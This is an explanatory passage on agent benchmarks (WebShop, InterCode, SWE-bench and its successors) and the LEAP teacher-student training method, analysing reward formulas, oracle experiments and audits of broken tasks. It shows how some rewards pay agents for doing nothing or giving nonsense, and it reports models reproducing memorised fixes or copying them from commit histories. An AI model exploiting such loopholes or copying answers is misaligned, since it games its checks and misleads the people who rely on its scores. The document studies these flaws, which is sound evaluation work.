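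After reinforcement learning, the agent searched exactly once and opened exactly one product in every episode. This is a sensible response to the reward, because a missing option rules out success but removes only one term from the fraction, so buying the first plausible product still earns a fairly high reward. The researchers took this behavior as a sign that more exploration was needed. The success rate changed by only two tasks out of 500, which is too small to mean anything when the imitation agent's success rate had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three training runs. Even the 2.5-point gain in task score is not much larger than the run-to-run spread of 1.9.

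Eight crowd workers took the test, averaging a score of 75.5 and a success rate of 50%. The experts in the table are the five best of these workers. The best worker succeeded on 69.5% of tasks and the worst on 10%. The weaker workers tended to search once and buy the first product they opened, much like the agent after reinforcement learning.

### The Choice oracle

An agent can fail because its query returned nothing suitable or because it chose badly from good results. To separate these causes, Yao and colleagues built the Choice oracle, which takes over after someone else has entered the query. It opens every product in the results, tries all of its options, uses the hidden scoring data to calculate the reward for each possible purchase, and buys the best one. It needs the hidden data because the first purchase ends the episode, so it can't learn the rewards by buying.

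This makes episodes very long and unlike real shopping. Opening 50 products and returning to the list takes 100 clicks before the oracle selects any options, and a shoe in eight sizes and five colours adds 40 combinations.

| Source of the query | Success rate with the query writer's own choices | Success rate with the Choice oracle | Task score with the Choice oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, pasted in (rule) | 9.6% | 52.6% | 79.7 |
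| BART (imitation agent) | 29.1% | 57.6% | 83.0 |
| Human experts' first query | 59.6% | 57.9% | 82.1 |
| Human experts' last query | 59.6% | 61.0% | 84.4 |

The imitation agent's success rate doubles when the oracle, which checks every result against the answer key, chooses for it. About 28 points of the agent's shortfall therefore came from poor choices among results it already had. The human experts gain almost nothing from the oracle, although they had opened about two products each.

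The oracle tries everything, so its remaining failures occur only when no purchase in the 50 results would earn full reward. That happened on about 40% of tasks even with the experts' queries. The target always qualifies, so on those tasks the search had missed it, and no other result counted as an adequate substitute under the scoring data. The oracle uses only one query per task, so an agent that searches repeatedly could do better. Three quarters of the human sessions also used only one query.

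When requests were pasted in as search queries, the target was missing from the results more than half the time, yet the oracle succeeded on 52.6% of tasks. It must therefore have sometimes earned full reward with a different product.

The experiment probably understates how much the query matters. The oracle does equally well whether a query ranks the right product first or 45th, but an agent with 15 steps would never get as far as the 45th result.

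The researchers did not build a corresponding oracle for search, which would supply a perfect query and leave the choosing to the agent. An oracle can't try every possible query because there are infinitely many. It could search for the target's name, but the target would then almost always be the first result, leaving the agent nothing to choose. That would amount to giving the agent a reference solution.

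Much newer agents still have trouble choosing products, although studies differ on where they go wrong. Half of the 62 failures in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* were purchases of the right kind of product in the wrong size, colour or quantity. *SkillPyramid* (2026), which builds up reusable skills from an agent's experience, reports the same kind of error. It also found general lessons less useful in WebShop than in ALFWorld because each request depends on its own details. In *HarnessX* (2026), which automatically revises the software around a model, the largest group of remaining failures, 46%, involved the wrong product altogether.

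### Good purchases that lose points

All of these failure counts depend on the reward, which is sometimes too low for a purchase that a person would accept. Yao and colleagues checked this by rescoring 200 human purchases by hand, using the same formula but accepting synonyms. For example, if the request called for "lightweight", a product described as "easy carry" got the point.

Average workers scored 74.9 under the reward function and 76.3 when scored by hand. The gap was much wider for experts, who scored 81.5 under the reward function and 89.9 by hand. Careless shoppers buy products that are wrong by any standard, while careful shoppers find products that fit the request in substance but don't match the labels word for word. An agent that improves beyond a certain point will therefore lose a growing share of its points because of inexact matches with the labels.

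The hand score was never lower than the automatic one, and the researchers call the automatic score a reasonably close lower bound. But their procedure could only add points for synonyms, and was not designed to find purchases that the reward had overrated, such as the face cream that counted as an eye patch.

WebShop's original matching rules rejected "light weight" for "lightweight", and "organic" in a title if the request treated it as an option. *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a master's thesis by one of WebShop's creators, rewrote the rules to accept close spellings and synonyms and to search the whole product page. On the expert purchases, the new function gave a score of 87.7, close to the 89.9 from scoring by hand. Most of the remaining errors came from numbers written as words and from synonyms taken out of context, such as "blue" as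 a mood. *AgentBench* and *ExpeL* still used the original formula.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LASER*, gave GPT-4 separate instructions for each kind of page, and the agent succeeded on 50% of the test requests. They then read 30 of its failures on the development set. In nine, they judged the purchase to be fine, including a green table lamp for a living room that was within budget and earned a reward of 0.666. In twelve, the search engine had returned nothing suitable for a reasonable query. Only the other nine were clear mistakes by the agent, such as buying women's shoes in the right colour and size but without the high heels.

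If the same proportions held on the test set, about 15% of all tasks would end in acceptable purchases that were counted as failures, and the agent's true success rate would be nearer 65%. Thirty cases is a small sample, and the researchers were judging their own agent. Still, their findings agree with the Choice oracle results that search causes many of the failures, and with the hand scoring that the labels are too strict.

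### Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues also tested their agents on the real Amazon site, using 100 of the test requests and no further training. A program converted each Amazon page into WebShop's text format and translated the agent's clicks back into Amazon addresses. The program handled option choices and purchases itself, so the agents never placed an order. Amazon has no hidden attribute labels, so the researchers scored each purchase by hand with the WebShop formula. Yang's thesis reports the results of the same test on eBay.

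| Task score / success rate | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |

The trained agents did about as well on Amazon as in the simulation. They did somewhat worse on eBay, which does not allow some of the product categories and sometimes returned no results for a long query. Human workers on Amazon scored 88.0 and succeeded on 65% of tasks, but took 815 seconds per task, while the trained agents took less than 8.

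The evidence that the training carried over is stronger for the task score than for the success rate. On Amazon, the imitation agent beat the rule by 16 points of score, but by only eight successes in 100 tasks. The rule's success rate was twice as high on Amazon as in WebShop, which the researchers attributed to Amazon's better search engine. When Ma and colleagues repeated the test with their GPT-4 agent, it succeeded on 62% of the Amazon tasks, compared with 50% in WebShop, and they gave the same explanation. That explanation is plausible because the Choice oracle showed that search limited good shoppers in WebShop. But both teams scored the Amazon purchases by hand and the WebShop purchases automatically, so some of the improvement may come from human scorers accepting products that WebShop's labels would have rejected.

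## InterCode and code repair: tasks with a reference solution

In InterCode's Bash and SQL tasks, an agent that typed the stored reference command as its first action would earn full reward, whereas a teacher that knows WebShop's target product still has to find it.

### Query and gold

Yang and colleagues designed InterCode so that researchers could turn existing collections of coding problems into interactive tasks. A task needs only two fields. The "query" field holds a request in ordinary English, which the agent reads. The "gold" field holds the answer, or code that produces it, and the agent never sees this field.

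The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. The program Docker builds the container from written instructions, so every agent starts with the same files. Language models sometimes write destructive commands, and the container keeps the damage from spreading outside it.

At each turn the agent sends code, the container runs it, and the agent reads the output, which may be an error message. Changes such as new files persist from one turn to the next. The episode ends when the agent sends "submit" or uses up its turns, which the original experiments limited to ten. The agent can write anything, so there is no list of admissible actions. Yang and colleagues call an action admissible if its code runs without error, and they report the share of actions that do not.

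| Version | Tasks | Source | Hidden reference | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 200 | NL2Bash, a collection of commands with English descriptions | A Bash command | Similarity of the latest output and of the changes to files |
| SQL | 1,034 | Spider, a set of questions about 20 databases | An SQL query | Overlap and order of the records returned |
| Python | 117 | MBPP, a set of short programming exercises | Unit tests | Share of tests passed |

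The descriptions in NL2Bash were too vague to grade and did not refer to any actual set of files. Yang and colleagues added file and folder names and built three file systems for the commands to act on. They made the first more intricate than the others, and most models did worse on it. A fourth group of tasks works with any file system.

In one sample SQL episode, the agent had to name the TV channel that shows a series with the episode "A Love of a Lifetime". The agent was GPT-3.5 with a ReAct prompt, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before each action. It first listed the tables and found one for channels and one for series. It looked up the episode and got a channel number, 700. Its next query failed because it had guessed a column name that didn't exist. It listed the columns of the channel table, corrected the name, got the answer "Sky Radio" and submitted. The reference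 query finds the same record in one step by joining the two tables. The agent still earned full reward, because the reward depends only on how its result compares with the reference result.

In the SQL tasks, an agent mainly lacks the table and column names. GPT-3.5 answered 10.5% of the questions when it had to write a single query without them. When Yang and colleagues put a description of the relevant tables in the prompt, it answered 67.9%. The Bash requests usually name the files involved and often hint at the right command, and GPT-3.5 solved 34.5% of those tasks with one command.

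Extra turns did not always help. On the Bash tasks, the ReAct agent could take up to ten turns and choose when to submit, but it solved only 20.5%. This is possibly because the reward depends only on the latest output, so an agent that finds the answer and then runs another command to check it will submit the wrong output. The paper's higher multi-turn scores come from "Try Again", which ends an episode as soon as the reward reaches 1 and so gives the agent the benefit of scoring information during the test.

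### Partial credit for a Bash command

A Bash request can ask for information, such as the number of files in a folder, or for a change, such as moving a folder. The software therefore runs the reference command in a second, identical container and compares both the outputs and the changes to files:

$$r = 0.34\,\mathrm{sim}(A_{\text{out}}, G_{\text{out}}) + 0.33\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{erf}(d)\bigr) + 0.33\,\frac{c}{n}.$$

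Here $A_{\text{out}}$ is the agent's latest output and $G_{\text{out}}$ is the output of the reference command. The function sim measures how similar their wording is, from 0 to 1. $d$ is the number of file changes that only the agent or only the reference command made. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as $d$ grows, with $\mathrm{erf}(1) \approx 0.843$. $n$ is the number of file changes that both made, and $c$ is the number of those in which the agent's file has the right contents. If there are no shared changes, $c/n$ counts as 1.

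Suppose the task is to join all the text files in a folder into one new file. The reference command prints nothing and adds a file. Now suppose the agent runs a command that prints nothing, forgets to create the file, and submits. Counting two empty outputs as a match, one required change is missing and there are no shared changes to check, so

$$r = 0.34 + 0.33 \times 0.157 + 0.33 \approx 0.72.$$

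The task counts as failed, but the agent gets almost three quarters of the reward for doing nothing useful.

| Submission | Output | Set of changes | File contents | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Output matches, one required change missing | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Everything correct, but a leftover scratch file | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
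| Output matches, right file changed, wrong contents | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Unrelated output to a question, no files touched | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The last row is the most troubling, because an agent can answer every question with nonsense and still average 0.66. A second missing change barely lowers the reward, since $\mathrm{erf}(1)$ is already close to the maximum. Yang and colleagues wanted the reward to give a capable agent credit for a near miss, and they describe the weights as arbitrary. The success rate is more informative than the average reward here, and a training method that used the raw reward would get a weak signal from most of its failures.

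The success rate has the opposite fault of being very strict. One sample request is "Count md5sum of all '*.py' files". md5sum prints a checksum, a string that identifies a file's contents. GPT-3.5 took "count" literally and twice answered 4. On its fourth attempt, it ran the reference command's chain of programs plus a final step that removed the hyphen md5sum prints after a checksum. The two chains must produce the same checksum, and the missing hyphen seems to be the only difference, yet the episode went on for six more turns and ended in failure.

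### Records in the right order

The SQL reward is a product of two factors. One is the number of records that appear in both results divided by the number that appear in either. The other depends on Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two orderings that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The software rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$r = \frac{|A\cap G|}{|A\cup G|}\cdot\frac{\tau+1}{2}.$$

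Suppose a question asks for a shop's four best-selling books in order. The reference query returns A, B, C and D, and the agent's query returns B, A, C and E. Three books appear in both lists and five appear in at least one, so the first factor is 3/5. Two of the three pairs of shared books are in the right order and one is not, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 1/3$ and the second factor is $(1/3+1)/2 = 2/3$. The reward is $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$, and the task counts as failed.

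This formula penalizes some small mistakes heavily. An agent that returns all four books but sorts them from worst to best gets $\tau = -1$ and a reward of 0, the same reward as an error message. A record with its fields in a different order, such as (29, "Ross") instead of ("Ross", 29), does not count as a match.

It can also penalise a correct answer. One question asks for the id, name and number of countries of each continent. Neither the question nor the reference query specifies an order, so SQL lets a database return the rows in any order. An agent's query could therefore return the right records in a different order and lose reward.

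In the Python version, the agent writes a function, and the reward is the share of hidden unit tests that it passes. Each test calls the function with chosen inputs and checks the result. There is no reference command to imitate, and any function that behaves correctly passes, however the agent wrote it. During the episode, the agent can also write its own tests and run them in the interpreter.

### A solution without a way back

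A reference command is written for an untouched container, so it doesn't show the agent how to undo changes it has already made. ALFWorld's list of facts, by contrast, stays correct after the agent makes mistakes.

In the text-file example, suppose the agent's first attempt left a file called all.txt in the folder. If the agent now runs the reference command, the new file will also include the contents of all.txt, so its contents will be wrong and the folder will have an extra file. The agent has to delete all.txt first, but the gold field doesn't include that step. Some mistakes can't be repaired at all. If the task is to delete the empty folders in a directory and the agent has deleted the full ones too, no command will restore their contents. The container does hold some of the missing information, because InterCode uses the version-control program git to list every file change since the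 start of the episode. A teacher could combine that list with the reference command, but would still have to work out the repair.

Mistakes do much less harm in the SQL tasks. All the reference queries only read the database, so they still work after any number of failed queries, and a mistake uses up one turn. The exception is an agent that changes the data. Yang and colleagues gave the agent's account full privileges and, since no task needs to modify anything, did not include a step to restore the database between tasks. A table deleted in one task would still be missing in later tasks.

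A reference query is also hard to learn from, because it uses table and column names that the student has not yet read. A student trained to copy it as a first action would learn to guess names. Yang and colleagues found that models already tend to do this on their first turn. But the missing information is much easier to find than a mug in ALFWorld, because one command lists all the tables in a database.

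A language model can turn a solution into advice that fits the student's current attempt. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) cut programming problems down to one-sentence summaries and had ten models try to solve them over five rounds. After each failed attempt, another model gave feedback. It could see the full problem and a correct solution, but was told not to reveal the solution. On APPS, a set of programming exercises, the models passed 3.4% of the test cases with only their own criticism, 38.1% with a paragraph of feedback, and 42.8% with suggested changes to particular lines. In a single attempt at the full problem, they passed 33.5%.

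Much of that gain came from feedback that restored details the summaries had left out, so the gain overstates the value of advice. The model giving the feedback also made mistakes, even though it could see the solution. On one of the three sets of problems, its line-by-line suggestions were right about whether the code worked only 77% of the time. These were easy conditions, because a student that submits a new program each round has no damaged files to repair.

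### Errors in the Bash data

Yang and colleagues tested InterCode by submitting each reference command as an agent's answer and checking that it ran and earned a reward of 1. This check catches a command that crashes or a reward function that scores a matching answer incorrectly, but not a command that does the wrong thing, because the software compares the command with itself.

Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, read every pair of request and command in the Bash data. They counted 224 pairs, more than the 200 tasks in the InterCode paper, and found 113 of them invalid.

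| Fault | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Request impossible or incomplete | 17 |
| Reference command wrong, or does not run | 24 |
| Container lacks a file, setting or program that the task needs | 18 |
| Faulty request and faulty command | 29 |
| Faulty command and faulty container | 3 |
| All three faults | 11 |
| Duplicate of another pair | 11 |
| Valid | 111 |

The reference command was wrong in 67 pairs, or 30%. On those tasks, an agent that does exactly what the user asked can be marked as failing, and a teacher that reads the command will teach the wrong thing. Choudhury and Sodhi fine-tuned a student on InterCode Bash with such a teacher in 2024, before these corrections existed.

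Westenfelder and colleagues repaired 82 pairs, dropped 20 that they could not repair, and removed the duplicates. They then wrote new tasks to reach 300, each with two different commands that solve it, and released the result as InterCode-ALFA. They also fixed a bug in the script that resets the containers, which had let the agent's file system become different from the one in which the reference command runs. Because the reward compares the two file systems, this difference could cause a correct answer to be scored as a failure.

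The second commands let them measure how often InterCode's output comparison rejects a correct answer. They tested it on 300 pairs of equivalent commands and 300 pairs of commands for different tasks, and it recognised only 65% of the equivalent pairs. In a typical case, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both print the disk usage of the current folder, but the first prints a plain number and the second prints a rounded size with a unit.

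The real rejection rate for answers like these is probably higher, because Westenfelder and colleagues accepted any pair of outputs with a similarity of at least 0.75, while InterCode requires a full match for success. But they chose the second commands to be alternatives, and an agent will often write something closer to the reference. InterCode's method almost never accepted a wrong command, with a precision of 99%, but the wrong commands in this test were answers to other requests, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a command that was only slightly wrong.

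When GPT-4 read the request, both commands and both outputs, it recognised 91% of the equivalent pairs and made almost no false matches. Without the outputs, it recognised 51%. A model that judges commands needs to see what they do, because changing one option can completely change the result, and two commands with no words in common can have the same effect.

GPT-4 solved 34% of the original Bash tasks with a single command and 68% of the tasks in InterCode-ALFA, which has corrected tasks and a more tolerant comparison. Other differences in the tasks and prompts mean the two scores are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many of the original failures were due to faults in the benchmark.

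### Repairing an existing program

In InterCode, agents often make repairs, but only to their own commands, such as rewriting one line after misnaming a column. Programmers spend much of their time fixing other people's programs, where the fault may be anywhere in thousands of files. SWE-bench (2023) tests this skill.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the parts of a task:

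- The issue text is a user's description of a bug or a missing feature.
- The repository is the project's complete code, as it was just before someone fixed the issue.
- The reference patch, or gold patch, is the change that the human developer made.
- The hidden tests come in two sets. The tests in one set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The tests in the other pass both before and after, and check that the patch has not broken anything else.

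The agent receives the issue text and the repository. It can read every file, so little about the program's current state is hidden from it, but it does not see the reference solution or the scoring data. To grade the agent's patch, the software applies it to a fresh copy of the repository and runs the tests. The patch succeeds only if all of them pass.

The reference patch has a smaller role here than the reference command has in InterCode, because the grader never compares the agent's patch with it. Instead, it is used to check the set-up, and SWE-bench's documentation gives a command that runs the reference patches through the same grading process. If a reference patch fails, the fault must lie in the tests or the computer system. Such failures do occur. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it could validate on its own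 machines.

### What tests can check

Tests check what a program does, so they can accept a correct patch that is written differently from the developer's. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Its pattern for valid names ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The developer replaced it with `\Z`, which matches only at the end. Another programmer might keep the pattern and add a line that rejects any name containing a line break. A comparison of the two patches would find nothing in common, but both would pass a test that submits a name ending in a line break. A patch that rejected every username would also pass that test, so the regression tests are needed too.

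A test can check only what its writer thought of, and SWE-bench's test writers usually had one particular patch in mind. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

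The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that is too narrow because it requires a detail of the reference patch that the issue never mentions. One task is to add support for type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds, to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The developer's patch added a function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

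In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not ask for. For example, a developer of the mathematics package SymPy fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests cover all three. The task description covers only one, so models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

These flaws limit how high an agent can score without having seen the answers. About 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed, so an agent that solved every sound task and no flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers had considered almost impossible, apparently because the answers were in its training data. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced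 it. When OpenAI tested models from three companies, each could reproduce parts of some issue texts or reference patches from memory.

Tests can also be too loose and accept patches that don't do the job. In February, OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer repair tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong, with an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The most common problem was tests that were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register for a website without an email address, but every relevant test supplies one, so a patch that kept the old requirement would pass. In another task, the tests require the wrong answer because the developers had programmed "is not one of" to behave exactly like "is one of", written tests to match, and corrected the mistake only later.

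OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

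The two audits differ on which fault is most common. Loose tests were the most common fault in the LessWrong audit, but the engineers named them as the main problem in only 9.4% of OpenAI's tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Loose tests produce few failures, so the filter may have missed many of these tests, while a random sample would not have. The LessWrong audit is less thorough in other ways, with one auditor relying heavily on the AI model Claude.

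Even a sound set of tests doesn't check much of what a project's maintainers care about, such as whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed every test. METR does not treat this result as a limit on what the agents could do, because the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their patches after the maintainers commented.

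### Tests as a source of reward

Training sets such as SWE-Gym provide real repositories, issues and runnable tests in the same format as SWE-bench. A training program can let a model attempt each task many times, run the tests, and keep the successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It can also use the test results as the reward in reinforcement learning. Neither method needs the reference patch once the tests exist.

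An agent's reward depends heavily on how its test results are combined. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a general environment for coding agents in which a task consists of an instruction, set-up commands and checking commands, and the default reward is the share of checks that pass. If a repair task has two tests for the bug and 48 regression tests, an agent that changes nothing would pass the 48 and earn 0.96. SWE-bench avoids this problem by requiring every test to pass, but it gives no credit for a partial repair.

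During training, a test that is too narrow gives no reward for a correct patch, so the model loses a useful example. A test that is too loose rewards an incomplete patch, which makes similar patches more likely. Loose tests are therefore more dangerous in a training set, although narrow ones do more to lower benchmark scores.

### Repair benchmarks in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro no longer reliably measure the strongest models. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

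AI companies still report the scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave SWE-Bench Pro results when they launched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a note about possible memorisation. OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks from either audit, so other researchers cannot simply remove the broken ones. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard include its audit results, a list of the hidden requirements in its tests, and a separate score on the cleanest tasks.

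Newer benchmarks use private code to keep the answers out of training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from real companies' codebases, involving work such as billing, tax calculation and moving customers between systems. Eight combinations of model and agent software each tried every task eight times. The best result in September 2026 was 38.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, or 31 successes in 80 attempts on only ten problems. Models are unlikely to have seen the solutions, but outside researchers can't inspect the tasks or tests, as they did to find the faults in InterCode and SWE-Bench Pro.

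## LEAP: training on corrections from a teacher that sees the answer

LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege) is a training method that uses the hidden information in all three benchmarks. Choudhury and Sodhi built it on DAgger. Its expert is OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which reads the answers before it gives advice, rather than a hand-written program like ALFWorld's, so nobody has to write a new expert for each benchmark.

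### The training loop

The student for ALFWorld and WebShop is Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Before any training, it solved one of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games. It writes a short reason before each action, so the training examples need reasons too. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Clone demonstrations. For ALFWorld and WebShop, these are existing recordings of successful play, which contain no reasons. GPT-4o makes up a reason for each recorded action, using only what the player had seen by then. The student learns to predict the reason and the action from the history.
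2. Run the student on the training tasks.
3. Keep the episodes in which it failed.
4. Give GPT-4o each failed episode along with the privileged information for that task. It writes a better reason and a better action for the steps that need them.
5. Retrain the student on the demonstrations and all the corrections so far.
6. Go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the version that does best on validation tasks.

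GPT-4o corrects each step using the student's original actions up to that point as the history. If the student opened five drawers in a row, GPT-4o can correct its choice at the second drawer and again at the fourth, and the history for the later correction still includes the first three drawers. One failed ALFWorld game of 30 steps can therefore supply up to 30 training examples, all in situations the student reached itself.

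The training loop never runs the corrected actions, so a bad correction enters the training data unchecked. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, avoids this problem in its adaptation of DAgger to software repair. The student starts an episode, and an expert model takes over partway through and finishes it. Only episodes that succeed according to the benchmark's reward become training data.

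LEAP also differs from DAgger in correcting only failures. A student that finds the mug on its 28th step gets no advice about searching faster, although the same search might run out of steps in the next game.

### What GPT-4o reads

| Benchmark | World state | Scoring data | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The objects the task needs and where they are | | A shortest sequence of actions that solves the game |
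| WebShop | | The required attributes and option, and the price limit | The name of a product that meets every requirement |
| InterCode Bash | | The reference command, which the reward function also uses | The same command |

For ALFWorld, GPT-4o sees an action sequence that solves the whole task, which is far more than the location of a mug. In Choudhury and Sodhi's formal description, the hidden state is recomputed at every step, but their prompt has room for only one description of it per task. They take some of that description from recorded demonstrations. It is therefore correct at the start of the game but goes out of date when the student moves something, and GPT-4o has to work out the change from the episode.

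The teacher can usually do so because it reads the whole failed episode at once. When it corrects step 2, it can therefore see what the student found at step 20, which is another kind of privileged information. For this reason, the instructions limit each reason the teacher gives to what the student had observed by that step.

The InterCode prompt in the paper's appendix is for SQL tasks, although all the InterCode results are for Bash. The paper does not give the exact wording of the Bash prompt.

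### A cellphone on the desk

The most important rule in the prompt forbids the teacher, GPT-4o, from putting "any information from your privileged state" into the improved reasons. The teacher must instead give a general principle, such as where that kind of item is usually found.

In one training game, the student has to find two cellphones. It opens drawer 1, finds nothing, plans to try drawer 2, and continues through the drawers one by one. GPT-4o, which can read that a cellphone is on desk 1, replaces the student's action with "go to desk 1" and gives the reason that cellphones are often found in places like desks. At a later step, it makes the same correction and adds that searching all the drawers in order is inefficient.

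The reason gives nothing away, but the action does, because GPT-4o chose the desk knowing that the phone was there. In a single game the student has no way to learn this choice. Over many games, the choices add up to a record of where phones tend to be. Suppose that in ten similar training games the phone is on a desk seven times and in a drawer three times, and GPT-4o sends the student to the right place each time. Supervised fine-tuning on these ten examples pushes the student towards choosing the desk with probability 0.7. At test time, Choudhury and Sodhi sample from the model at a temperature of 0.3, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the choice came down to a single word, the student would then go to the desk about 94% of the time:

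$$\frac{0.7^{1/0.3}}{0.7^{1/0.3}+0.3^{1/0.3}} \approx \frac{0.305}{0.305+0.018} \approx 0.94.$$

The paper gives an example from a test game in which the student must put a watch in a safe. The cloned student checks the side table and then twelve shelves until it runs out of time. After one round of corrections, the student goes from the side table to the dresser, reasoning that dressers often contain valuables, and finds the watch there.

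In WebShop, the corrections are mostly about when to stop. In one episode, the customer wants a product of 13.5 fluid ounces, and the student opens the features page of a product that does not come in that size. GPT-4o sends it back to the search page. In another, the student moves back and forth between pages, and GPT-4o tells it to buy the item it is viewing. The WebShop prompt instructs GPT-4o to make few corrections, discourages changes to search queries, and includes the fact that a poor purchase earns partial credit while an unfinished episode earns nothing. This advice is good for raising the task score but does less for the success rate.

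### Results on the three benchmarks

| Test | GPT-4o playing alone | Cloned student | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen rooms, success rate | 54.3% | 68.6% | 96.4% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| ALFWorld, unseen rooms, success rate | 65.7% | 65.7% | 91.0% | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| WebShop, task score | 58.4 | 29.4 | 51.8 | 61.8 | above 58.4 |
| InterCode Bash, 8B student, success rate | 71.3% | 41.4% | 49.9% | | |
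| InterCode Bash, 70B student, success rate | 71.3% | 60.3% | 71.8% | | |

Almost all the improvement in ALFWorld came in the first round, when the student went from 88 solved games to 122 in unseen rooms. It lost ten of those games in the second round, nine of them heating and lamp tasks. It recovered most of those nine in the next round and finished with 123.

The average number of actions in unseen rooms fell from 18.6 to 11.9 in the first round, but every failed game counts as 30 actions, so most of the fall comes from fewer failures. In the games the student won, the average fell from 12.7 to 10.1.

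On InterCode, the students trained on two of the four sets of Bash tasks and were tested on the other two. The 70-billion-parameter student caught up with GPT-4o, but used 5.1 commands per task compared with GPT-4o's 3.8. The 8-billion-parameter student stayed more than 20 points behind. Choudhury and Sodhi also list GPT-4 at 48.5% from the original InterCode experiments, but that figure is a poor baseline for LEAP because it covers all 200 tasks and comes from the more lenient "Try Again" set-up.

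Choudhury and Sodhi present the ALFWorld result as a weak student overtaking a strong teacher, but the GPT-4o that scored 65.7% was playing without the privileged information. As a teacher, GPT-4o had the location of every important object and a full solution. With those it would presumably have won nearly every game, though the paper has no score for GPT-4o playing with them. The result shows that a small model can learn to play better than a much larger one that has had no practice at the game, but not that the student knows more than the teacher that corrected it. Their theorem compares the student with the privileged teacher, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the realizability gap.

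### Why ALFWorld gained most

Choudhury and Sodhi credit most of the student's lead over GPT-4o in ALFWorld to better searching. GPT-4o looks where internet text suggests an object would be, but ALFWorld's homes have their own patterns of where objects are found. This explanation fits the success of Chen and Chen's script, which relies on those patterns. A teacher that sees the world state mostly gives the student the same information in the form of advice.

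The scores by task type suggest that searching is only part of the story.

| Unseen rooms, success rate | Pick and place | Examine in light | Pick two | Clean | Heat | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o playing alone | 91.7% | 100% | 76.5% | 35.5% | 56.5% | 52.4% |
| Cloned student | 66.7% | 66.7% | 35.3% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| After one round of LEAP | 83.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 95.2% |

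Every type of task starts with a search, and GPT-4o did very well on the plain placing tasks. It did badly when it also had to clean, heat or cool the object. The pattern was the same in seen rooms, where it solved 12% of cooling tasks. It seems more likely that GPT-4o did not know how the game expects a player to wash or chill something than that the objects in those tasks were harder to find. The demonstrations contain those steps, and the cloned student beat GPT-4o on all three types of task that need them. The student was weak on the tasks GPT-4o did well on, and the corrections mostly repaired that weakness.

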